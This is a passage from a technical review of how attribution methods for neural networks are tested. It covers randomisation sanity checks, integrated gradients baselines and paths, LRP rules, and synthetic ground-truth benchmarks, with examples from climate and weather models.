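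| Cell | Anomaly | Gradient in A | Attribution in A | Gradient in B | Attribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the signs are ignored, both networks rank the cells 1, 2, 3, 4, the same order as the anomalies, so the rank correlation between the networks is 1. With the signs kept, network A ranks the cells 1, 3, 4, 2 and network B ranks them in reverse, so the correlation is −1. Similarly, a network with random weights could produce strong colours over the eastern tropical Pacific in an El Niño year just because the anomalies there are large.

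*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this effect directly by multiplying ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors, in place of gradients, and comparing the two products. The photograph dominated both products, even when the vectors differed drastically.

The architecture can also produce an outline in the attribution map when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one 3 × 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nearby units are active. Across a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient changes too, whatever the filter's weights. A sharp front in a temperature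 field might show up in the same way.

An earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had concluded that random and trained networks give similar explanations. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced the result for their method on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and including black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places.

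When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and fell no further. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by different random vectors have an average correlation of 0.42, so the multiplication alone would produce the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They added that the test had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, but that this did not show the method to be trustworthy.

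The reply resolves the issue for signed attribution values but not for images of them. Sundararajan and Taly agree that careless visualisation loses information, and a scientist who looks only at the brightest parts of an attribution map also ignores the signs. A faint area can be more informative than a bright one, as the eastern tropical Pacific was in the comparison of 2022 with 2025.

### When the correct map would not change

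A map can also stay the same after randomisation because it is correct for both the trained and the randomised network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) begins its argument with MNIST images, which contain nothing but a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks would then result more from the dataset than from the attribution method.

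Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. To measure the effect of the weights on the map for an image x, they average over several tasks t:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the probability is the chance that an image like x belongs to task t. Adebayo and colleagues had used only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld designed new ones in which the trained network must ignore something that a random network would respond to.

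In one task, half the digits were missing their bottom halves, and the network had to tell whole digits from damaged ones. In another, a digit could appear next to a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the shape. A third task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A network trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed, as did the plain gradient.

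These experiments covered only two methods, and the evidence is mainly example maps. The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, so its earlier failure was not a general property of the method. But the practical problem with the X-rays remains, because the map would still have looked plausible if training had gone wrong. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a test both methods pass is too weak to help choose between them.

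The same confounding could arise in climate research. If a network predicts winter rainfall from sea surface temperatures, and ENSO is both the best predictor and the largest anomaly, a network with random weights and a well-trained one may both produce attribution maps dominated by the Pacific.

### Noise, and layers that keep their information

Other researchers had begun to rank methods by the amount of change, treating the most changeable as the best. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared that ranking with a different kind of test on three ImageNet classifiers. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients,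 although guided backpropagation did worse than those three in the weight test. Binder and several co-authors had a stake in the outcome because they had helped to develop LRP, but anyone can check the arguments they use to explain why the two tests gave different results.

One argument concerns noise. For patches A and B from the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two fractions. One compares the average values of the patches, and the other compares their patterns:

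$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and c is a constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the fraction shrinks to c divided by a larger number. A method that produced pure noise would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

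Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. By their theorem, if two groups with the same number of signals feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times stronger, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

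Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore hardly change, and a method that showed a large change would be wrong. They conclude that researchers should use the weight test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their own comparison is also imperfect, because a photograph with blurred patches is a partly implausible input.

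### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two modified versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse than in the original test, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either the averaging removed only part of the noise, or noise accounts for only part of the gap.

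Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into a histogram with B bins and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the values spread over the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here, pᵢ is the share of values in bin i, e is the map from the trained network, and ê is the map from the fully random one. The reasoning is that a random network's outputs are less orderly, so a faithful map of it should also be less orderly, and q should be positive. Hedström and colleagues applied the measure to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random attributions.

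A drawback of the histogram is that it discards location. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different part of the map without changing the values, q would be zero. If it produced a completely uniform map, the entropy would be zero and q would be −1, the lowest possible score, even though the original pattern had vanished.

Researchers have not settled on one version of the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite image classification, used the efficient test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) kept the original layer-by-layer procedure and dropped SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but it still ranked pixels by absolute value. In climate science, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) scores methods on five properties, one of which is randomisation.

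### What a pass and a fail prove

An attribution method clearly fails the check if its map stays the same even though the randomised network behaves differently on the input in question and the correct explanation has changed. The comparison must also keep the signs of the attributions. The map then does not reflect what the network learned, at least on that task, and a researcher can reject the method as a tool for finding faults in the network. If any of these conditions is not met, the similarity may have another cause.

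Passing the test proves that an attribution map depends on the network's weights, but not that it depends on them correctly. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and plotted the output on a world map would pass, because the map would change completely whenever the weights did, yet the map would contain no information about the prediction. A method that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would also pass. So would integrated gradients with a misleading baseline, since its gradients still come from the trained network.

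### Checks on the Aurora weather model

In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) applied the weight test to Aurora, a large AI model from Microsoft that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. The GeoXplain tool computes and displays attribution maps of such forecasts. A user selects one number to explain, such as the humidity over the Alps at about 1,500 metres above sea level, and the tool attributes it to the temperatures, humidities and other fields that Aurora received as input.

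The baseline for integrated gradients is a copy of the input weather, smoothed over a scale of 2.5 degrees of latitude and longitude. The attributions therefore explain the effect of relatively small features. A warm anomaly that covers a continent is almost the same in the input and the baseline, so most of it gets little attribution even if the forecast depends on it heavily.

Koprolin and colleagues first checked completeness with 64 steps. In nine cases, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual difference in output ranged from 0.02% to 2.97%. For humidity over the Alps, it was below 1% in all but one case, where it was 1.02%. The largest gap came from a forecast at a single point, where the attributions added up to 7.71 instead of 7.94. For these forecasts, then, 64 steps approximate the integral well. The small gaps are not evidence for or against the blurred baseline,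 because an accurate sum would satisfy completeness for any baseline. The sum covers both weather states that Aurora takes as input, six hours apart, but the tool displays only the attributions for the later one, so the displayed map need not add up to the difference.

The weight test used three forecasts: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. Randomising the entire model with five random seeds for each forecast gave 15 runs per method. The integrated gradients maps collapsed to nearly constant fields in all 15. Their spatial energy, a measure of how strong a map's pattern is, fell to about 0.006% of its original value. The maps from RISE and ViT-CX, two methods that alter parts of the input and record the change in the forecast, also collapsed in all 15 runs. Plain gradient maps collapsed in ten runs and kept about 0.07% of their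 energy on average.

This is a pass, but probably an easy one. The gradient nearly disappeared, which suggests that the randomised Aurora hardly responded to its input. If changing the weather barely changes the output, any method that multiplies by a gradient or measures changes in the output will return an almost blank map. That includes input times gradient, whose maps can resemble the input when the network does respond. The drop in strength therefore cannot show whether the pattern on the original map came from Aurora's weights or from the weather.

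A harder test would scale the random weights so that the output varied as much as the trained model's, then compare the maps' patterns with signs included. The intermediate stages of the layer-by-layer test are more informative than the endpoint, as long as the partly random model still responds to the weather. Koprolin and colleagues report that the similarity and energy of the maps declined as they randomised more of the model. The closest equivalent of the label test would be to train a second Aurora on mismatched forecasts, but that would take far more computation.

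Koprolin and colleagues describe the checks as necessary for trustworthy attributions but not enough to establish scientific validity, and note that they tested most methods with only one setting. In their demonstration for Zurich, RISE and integrated gradients highlighted similar regions, which they took as a sign that the pattern was not merely an artefact of the path from the baseline. However, RISE replaces the masked parts of the input with the same blurred weather that serves as the baseline, so the agreement cannot rule out an effect of the baseline itself.

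### Correct locations with the wrong signs

Integrated gradients passed both randomisation tests in a study of point clouds, which are three-dimensional surveys made up of millions of measured points, but had trouble with another test. In *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024) studied a network that labels every point in a survey of Paris streets. They used integrated gradients to explain its predictions for buildings, vegetation and road markings, with three baselines: random points, all zeros, and an input chosen to make the network as uncertain as possible.

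With random weights, the rank correlations between the signed attributions and the originals lay between −0.04 and 0.13. With a network trained on shuffled labels, they lay between −0.01 and 0.02. Correlations between absolute values were somewhat larger, but none exceeded 0.24 in magnitude. By the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, integrated gradients clearly responded to both the weights and the labels.

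Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues then removed up to 80% of the points, starting with the highest attributions. If those points had supported the prediction, the network's average probability for the class should have dropped. It dropped when they ranked the points by absolute value but rose when they ranked them by signed value. They conclude that the method found the influential points but did not distinguish those that raised the probability from those that lowered it. The results also varied with the baseline, and the zero baseline worked best overall.

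The removal test has its own weaknesses, since a street scene with most of its points missing may be unlike the scenes the network was trained on. Removing a point is also different from moving its coordinates and colours to their baseline values, which is the change that integrated gradients measures. The researchers also used only seven steps for the integral, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so part of the error may be numerical. A completeness check like the one on Aurora would help separate numerical error from the other causes.

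In the 2018 dispute, the main evidence that integrated gradients responds to a network's weights was that attributions changed sign when the weights were randomised. The signs also changed with the weights in the point clouds, but the signs of the trained network's attributions were unreliable. A climate scientist needs a reliable sign to know whether a patch of warm ocean raised or lowered a rainfall forecast.

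## Synthetic tasks where the correct explanation is known

The wrong signs in the point-cloud study were discovered only indirectly, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a street scene. In a known-answer benchmark, researchers invent the relationship that a network has to learn, so they can calculate each input's contribution in advance. Mamalakis and colleagues built one such benchmark for climate prediction and later a second for networks that recognise shapes.

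### An invented climate

The first benchmark imitates the prediction of a regional climate variable, such as rainfall, from sea surface temperatures. Its inputs are one million maps of temperature anomalies in 458 ocean cells, each spanning 10 degrees of latitude and longitude. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the maps at random but gave the cells the same correlations with one another as in real observations. The output is a sum of 458 separate functions, one for each cell:

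$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each local function Cᵢ is piecewise linear, can change slope at five points, and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. The slopes are random but similar in neighbouring cells. A cell can respond more strongly to warmth than to cold, which mimics the uneven effects of El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. Because the cells do not affect one another's contributions, the correct attribution for cell i, relative to a baseline of zero, is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

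Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained just over 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Real temperature records contain far fewer than a million months, but comparing the network's attributions with the correct ones is fair only if the network has learned nearly the same function as F.

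Within each test map, the scores from integrated gradients had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions of the cells. Input times gradient, LRP-z and a version of occlusion that sets one cell at a time to zero all had the same average. Smooth gradient, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did no better than the plain gradient, with an average of almost zero.

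### Why gradient maps miss the contributions

The gradient scored low largely because the inputs are anomalies. Suppose a cell's local function is a straight line with a slope of 2. The gradient is 2 at any temperature, but the contribution is +2 when the cell is 1 degree warmer than average and −2 when it is 1 degree colder. Anomalies are negative about as often as they are positive, so cells where the gradient and contribution have the same sign roughly cancel those where they differ. In one test map, the gradient was negative over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific, which had raised the output, and positive over the tropical Atlantic, which had lowered it.

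The gradient can still be a faithful measure of sensitivity despite its low score. The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher encodes the data. If the inputs were sea surface temperatures in kelvin, they would all lie between about 270 and 305, and multiplying the gradient by them would hardly change its pattern.

Integrated gradients scored 0.8, but it would be exact on F itself. The gradient of F for a cell depends only on that cell's temperature, so the integral returns Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0), which is the true contribution. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and F. A network can predict the sum almost perfectly and still divide it wrongly among cells whose temperatures rise and fall together. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) later examined this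 problem.

Another benchmark result supports this reading. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied input times gradient to the linear regression, the average correlation with the correct explanation was only about 0.55. Input times gradient is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, so the entire shortfall came from the regression model.

In the nonlinear case, input times gradient should do worse than integrated gradients. Suppose a cell's contribution rises by 1 for the first degree above average and by 3 for each degree after that. A cell 2 degrees above average then contributes 4, but input times gradient multiplies 2 by the local slope of 3 and gives 6. But the two methods scored about the same, probably because the network's own errors obscured the difference. The benchmark is better at detecting methods that measure the wrong quantity than at choosing among the rest.

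### How an LRP rule loses the sign

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP did poorly for a different reason. With the negative signals dropped, the LRP formula becomes:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here z⁺ is the signal if it is positive and zero otherwise. The fraction is never negative, so every share is either zero or has the same sign as the relevance it came from. The process starts from a single number, the prediction, so every input's score is either zero or has the same sign as the prediction.

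One might expect the rule to leave out the inputs that lowered a positive prediction and to show only those that raised it. Mamalakis and colleagues found that it does so for a linear model. In their network, however, the rule gave positive scores to the entire Atlantic, which had actually lowered the output. A small network shows how this can happen:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$$

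For positive inputs this equals x₁ − x₂. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2 and the contributions are 3 and −1. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule ignores the second unit, because its signal to the output is negative, and assigns the full relevance of 2 to the first unit. The rule then divides this relevance in proportion to the signals that the first unit received, 3 and 1, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. x₂ gets positive relevance even though it lowers the output, because the rule ignores its negative effect through the second unit, which is stronger than its positive effect through the first.

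Across the test maps, the scores matched the absolute values of the true contributions better than the positive contributions alone. The rule can therefore indicate roughly which regions mattered. In one example, though, its correlation with the absolute contributions was 0.58, below the 0.8 that LRP-z reached with the signs included. A scientist looking at an attribution map that is red all over the Atlantic also cannot tell from it whether warm water there raised or lowered the predicted rainfall.

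### Circles and squares

Many geoscience networks look for shapes, such as fronts or cloud bands, and use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole map. The second benchmark, from *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, consists of 500,000 synthetic black-and-white images of 65 by 65 pixels. Each contains circular and square frames of random number, size and position. Pixels in a frame have the value 1, and all others have the value 0. The network had to decide whether the circles or the squares covered more area, and it was right for just over 99% of the 50,000 test images.

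The task determines the correct attribution. When the network chooses "squares", every pixel in a square frame should receive the same positive score, every pixel in a circular frame should receive the same negative score, and background pixels should receive zero. This again assumes a baseline of zero, which here means a blank image.

No method matched this pattern exactly in the examples the researchers examined. They identified three kinds of failure, and the table lists the methods prone to each. Deep Taylor decomposition is equivalent to the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in networks with ReLU units, but it is undefined for negative outputs.

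| Method | Correlation with the correct map | Noisy in deep networks | Loses the sign | Gives zero-valued inputs a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, LRP-z | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | If the baseline is zero |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No | No |
| LRP alpha-1-beta-0, Deep Taylor | 0.1–0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | About 0.4 | No | Yes | No |
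| LRP-comp | 0.8–0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| LRP-comp/flat | About 0.7 | No | No | No |

The noise comes from gradient shattering. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one piece to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradients at nearby inputs resemble one another in a shallow network, but that this resemblance disappears as networks get deeper and the gradient approaches white noise. The plain gradient, smooth gradient, and methods that multiply a gradient by the input or add gradients up are all prone to the problem. The noise was moderate in the shape network, which has only six layers with weights, and integrated gradients still gave most pixels in each frame the right sign.

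LRP-comp combines two rules to avoid both noise and lost signs. It uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers near the output, where positive and negative evidence separates, and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers below, where it keeps the maps smooth. LRP-comp/flat also spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of the lowest layers, which avoids all three failures but gives a coarser map.

To show the third failure, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate, as Kindermans and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. The predictions stayed the same, but the frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and LRP-comp gave the frames no attribution. Most of these maps highlighted only the outlines, where background pixels next to a frame still had nonzero values and gradients.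 Even from the maps made with LRP-comp, the most accurate method on the original images, a reader could conclude that the network did not use the shapes it was comparing. The maps were much the same for a new network trained on the shifted images.

The researchers call such methods "ignorant to zero input" and illustrate the problem with a sum of cosines. When every input is 0, each cosine equals 1 and seems to contribute 1 to the output, but these methods give every input a score of zero. These scores are correct if they are read as comparisons with a blank image, as the researchers suggest. It is wrong to read a zero as meaning that the network did not use the input.

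### Atmospheric rivers

The researchers then looked for the same failures in a climate application. Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of air rich in water vapour. ClimateNet is a collection of climate simulations in which experts have marked these bands and tropical cyclones on maps of individual days. A convolutional network received two wind components and the total water vapour for part of the globe, and classified the area as containing zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers. It was right in 62% of the test cases.

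The researchers examined one case in which the network correctly identified two rivers. The maps from the gradient, smooth gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-z were too noisy to interpret. Alpha-1-beta-0 gave only positive scores. LRP-comp and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds associated with both rivers. When the researchers asked why the network had rejected "no rivers", the clearer methods showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign. They concluded that the network had based its decision on the rivers.

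This conclusion is weaker than the results from the synthetic tasks, because nobody knows the correct attributions here. The researchers explain the extra noise by the network's depth, which was almost twice that of the shape network. But this network was also trained on only 2,370 examples, compared with 450,000 for the shape network, and it was wrong more than a third of the time. A poorly trained network may rely on scattered details, in which case a noisy map could be more faithful than one that neatly outlines the rivers. The researchers also warn against trusting an explanation just because it makes physical sense.

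Neglect of zero inputs is easier to demonstrate. Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, trained networks on ClimateNet to label each grid cell as part of a cyclone, part of an atmospheric river, or neither. They first rescaled each variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is common, and then explained the results with LRP-z. The cells that LRP-z marked as relevant to atmospheric rivers were mostly drier or moister than the global average of 19.3 kilograms of water vapour per square metre, which rescaling had turned into 0. Few were close to that average, and the researchers knew of no physical reason for the gap.

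Radke and colleagues suspected that the scaling caused the gap in the relevant values, since it gives an average cell a value of zero. So they added 10 to all the rescaled inputs and trained the network again. Its accuracy barely changed. The overlap between its labels and the experts', averaged over cyclones and rivers, fell from 38.1% to 37.8%. But a peak replaced the gap. They concluded that the network does use near-average humidity, and that LRP-z had hidden this.

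The shift removes the blind spot by moving the implied baseline from the mean water vapour, 19.3 kilograms per square metre, to a physically impossible value. The standard deviation is 15.8, so zero on the new scale stands for 19.3 − 158, or about −139 kilograms per square metre. An average cell now has a value of 10 and a very moist one perhaps 12, and LRP-z multiplies each by the network's weights. Because these values are so similar, the map should depend mostly on the weights, which makes it more like a sensitivity map. This may be why faint, noisy relevance appeared around the rivers after the shift. Retraining the network may also have changed the map, but similar results with a third scaling make it unlikely that retraining alone removed the blind spot.

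The study also found that high humidity counted both for and against a cell belonging to a cyclone, apparently depending on the shape of the moist area and the cell's distance from its centre. A score for each cell shows where the evidence is but cannot express a rule about shape, and no scaling can remove this limit.

### How noise builds up along the path

Integrated gradients averages gradients over many points, but this does not always remove the effects of shattering. On a flat stretch of the path, large gradients whose effects on the output cancel still enter the attributions. Suppose there are two inputs, each 1 above its baseline. In the first fifth of the path the gradients are 5 and 0, so the first input alone raises the output by 1. In the remaining four fifths they are 4 and −4, and the output does not change. Integrated gradients gives the first input 5 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2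 and the second −4 × 0.8 = −3.2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but most of their size comes from the last four fifths of the path, where the output did not change.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured saturation in three image classifiers. On average, the output completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. Yet the attributions from the later part of the path were between 1.7 and 2.5 times as large as those from the first part. For Inception-v3, the full attribution map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the map from the later part and 0.63 with the map from the first part.

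Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that these large gradients often don't cancel over the path, because gradients at different points tend to be correlated rather than pointing in random directions. Taking more steps does not help, since the error is in the integral itself and not in the approximation. A completeness check cannot detect the problem.

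All of these measurements come from image classifiers, whose scores level off once the object is recognisable. The output of a network that predicts a temperature may not level off, and that of the nearly linear network in the baseline experiment probably did not. Researchers can check by plotting the output and the gradients along the path, as Miglani and colleagues recommend, which takes almost no extra computation.

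### Other paths and other weights

Miglani and colleagues' remedy, Left-IG, stops the integral once the output has completed 90% of its rise. In the two-input example, it gives scores of 0.9 and 0. They tested it by removing pixels in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and comparing the effects. For Inception-v3, the difference was 0.28 for Left-IG, 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.16 for the flat part alone. By this measure, including the flat part made the ranking slightly worse.

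Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing, so the flat part of the path gets no weight. Walker and colleagues also place more steps where the output rises fastest, for example 31 of 50 steps in the first fifth of one path. They compared the method with ordinary integrated gradients, Left-IG, Guided IG and one other method on 5,000 photographs and three classifiers, and it had the best score in all twelve comparisons. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels from images given to ResNet-101, the area under the curve of the network's confidence was 0.108, against 0.181 for integrated gradients (lower is better).

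The weighting has a drawback that these tests cannot detect, because they use only the order of the pixels. Walker and colleagues state that the method satisfies the axioms of integrated gradients when the output never falls along the path. But by their formula, the scores add up to the integral of the squared rate of change, not to the change in the output. In the saturation example with one input, the attribution is 2 even though the output rises only from 0 to 1. The scores would also have the wrong units, such as degrees squared for a network that predicts temperature.

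A worse problem is that an input that lowers the prediction below its baseline value can get a positive score. For example, if the output is −x, the baseline 0 and the input 1, the gradient and the rate of change are both −1, so their product is +1. Rescaling could restore the correct total, but a climate scientist explaining negative anomalies would first have to check the signs.

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) weight the gradients differently, by averaging over baselines drawn from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this averaging is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the line, and that uniform sampling reduces the variance from gradient noise to one third of its original value. With uniform sampling, the weight is α, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This also halves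 the attribution when the gradient is constant, so the noise does not shrink relative to the signal. The weights are also largest near the input, where Miglani and colleagues found the flat stretches in image classifiers.

Guided IG changes the path instead. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% or so with the smallest gradients towards the input. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have become smaller. The path still runs from the baseline to the input, so the attributions remain complete.

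Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions separated the object in a photograph from the background, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one ImageNet classifier, Guided IG scored 0.71, integrated gradients 0.66, and a simple edge detector that does not use the network 0.61. But people had marked where the objects were, so a map that covers the object scores well even if the network relied on the background.

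On retinal scans, Guided IG scored 0.62, well below integrated gradients (0.83) and slightly below the edge detector. An unrestricted path may pass through images unlike any in the training data. When Kapishnikov and colleagues forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points, the score rose to 0.86. On natural photographs, Guided IG mostly scored higher without this restriction, so the right setting depends on the data.

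Avoiding large gradients can also distort how credit is divided among inputs. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1. Integrated gradients divides the total of 1.1 into 0.6 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. At the baseline, the gradient is 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG changes x₂ first. The output stays at zero until x₁ changes, so x₁ gets the full 1.1. If x₁ were warm water and x₂ an onshore wind, and rain needed both, the wind would get no credit.

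More recent methods choose the path in other ways. *IG2* (2024) follows gradients and also replaces the baseline. In one of its examples, the maximum of two inputs, the smaller input scores zero on the straight line but not with IG2. Because IG2 changes both the path and the baseline, the example does not show the effect of the path alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, split the difference between input and baseline into components and add the largest first, so that broad structures appear before fine detail. They prove that this order is optimal for reconstructing the image, but caution that this does not make the attributions faithful, and that the same is true of the straight line.

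### What the known answers leave out

The invented climate could not have tested these paths because its output, F, is a sum of separate functions, one for each cell. Every smooth path from zero to the input therefore gives cell i the same score, Cᵢ(xᵢ). Different paths can give different scores only when inputs interact. The real climate has many such interactions, since the effect of a warm patch of ocean can depend on the winds above it. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods on their benchmark may do less well when inputs interact.

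Adding interactions between inputs would make the benchmark more realistic but the correct attribution less certain. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the output differently, and neither division is clearly wrong. The benchmark's designer would have to choose one as correct, which would favour methods that divide the output the same way.

The shape benchmark has this difficulty too, because a single pixel is neither a circle nor a square. Its ground truth gives equal attribution to every pixel in a frame. But a network could recognise squares by their corners and estimate their size from the distance between the corners. A faithful map of that network would concentrate on the corners and score lower. The smooth maps of LRP-comp would lose less, which may partly explain why it came first.

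Both benchmarks also assume a baseline of zero, in tasks where zero is a sensible reference, so methods with a built-in zero baseline already have the right one. With any other baseline x′, the correct contribution in the invented climate would be Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ), and neither benchmark helps a scientist choose x′.

Another problem is that the known answer describes the invented function, while an attribution method explains the trained network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and judge explanations against the network. If the network in the first benchmark relied on one ocean cell for part of the contribution that the function assigns to its neighbour, a perfectly faithful map would show this and score below 1. Zhang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by setting their network's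 weights by hand, but such a network may behave differently from a trained one. For some weather models, researchers can derive a reference from physics instead.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtain the correct explanation from the trained network itself. They build synthetic images, tables and time series from separate parts, so they can remove a part without leaving an unnatural gap. They define a part's importance as how much the output drops when it is removed. They tested nine widely used methods, focusing on those that need only a network's inputs and outputs, and found significant limitations.

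Removing an input directly measures its effect on the network's output, but integrated gradients can rank inputs differently because it measures a different quantity. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃, and all three inputs equal 1. Removing x₁ or x₂ lowers the output by 1, and removing x₃ lowers it by 0.8, so x₃ ranks last. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero splits the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ equally, giving each 0.5, and gives x₃ 0.8, so x₃ ranks first.

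## Correlated inputs and networks that are equally accurate for different reasons

When two inputs always have the same value, the training data cannot determine how a network should divide its weight between them. If the target is the sum of two such inputs, a linear model predicts it perfectly with weights of 1 and 1, or with any other pair that adds up to 2. With a baseline of zero, each input's attribution is its weight times its value.

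| Weights | Attributions at (3, 3) | Joint score | Prediction at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 and −3 | 15 and −9 | 6 | 9 |

All three models correctly return 6 at (3, 3), and the attributions add up to 6 each time, but the individual scores differ widely. The last model gives the second input a large negative score, although the target always rises with that input. The attributions are not wrong, because the models compute different functions. Their outputs differ only on inputs such as (3, 2), which never occur in the data, so a test on held-out data would not reveal the difference.

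A model's random starting weights can affect which solution it reaches. In this example, the inputs are equal, so each step of ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. A model that starts at 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 1.2 and 0.8. To reach 5 and −3, it would have to start with weights 8 apart, which is unlikely. Deep networks with hundreds of correlated inputs have many more ways to arrive at different solutions.

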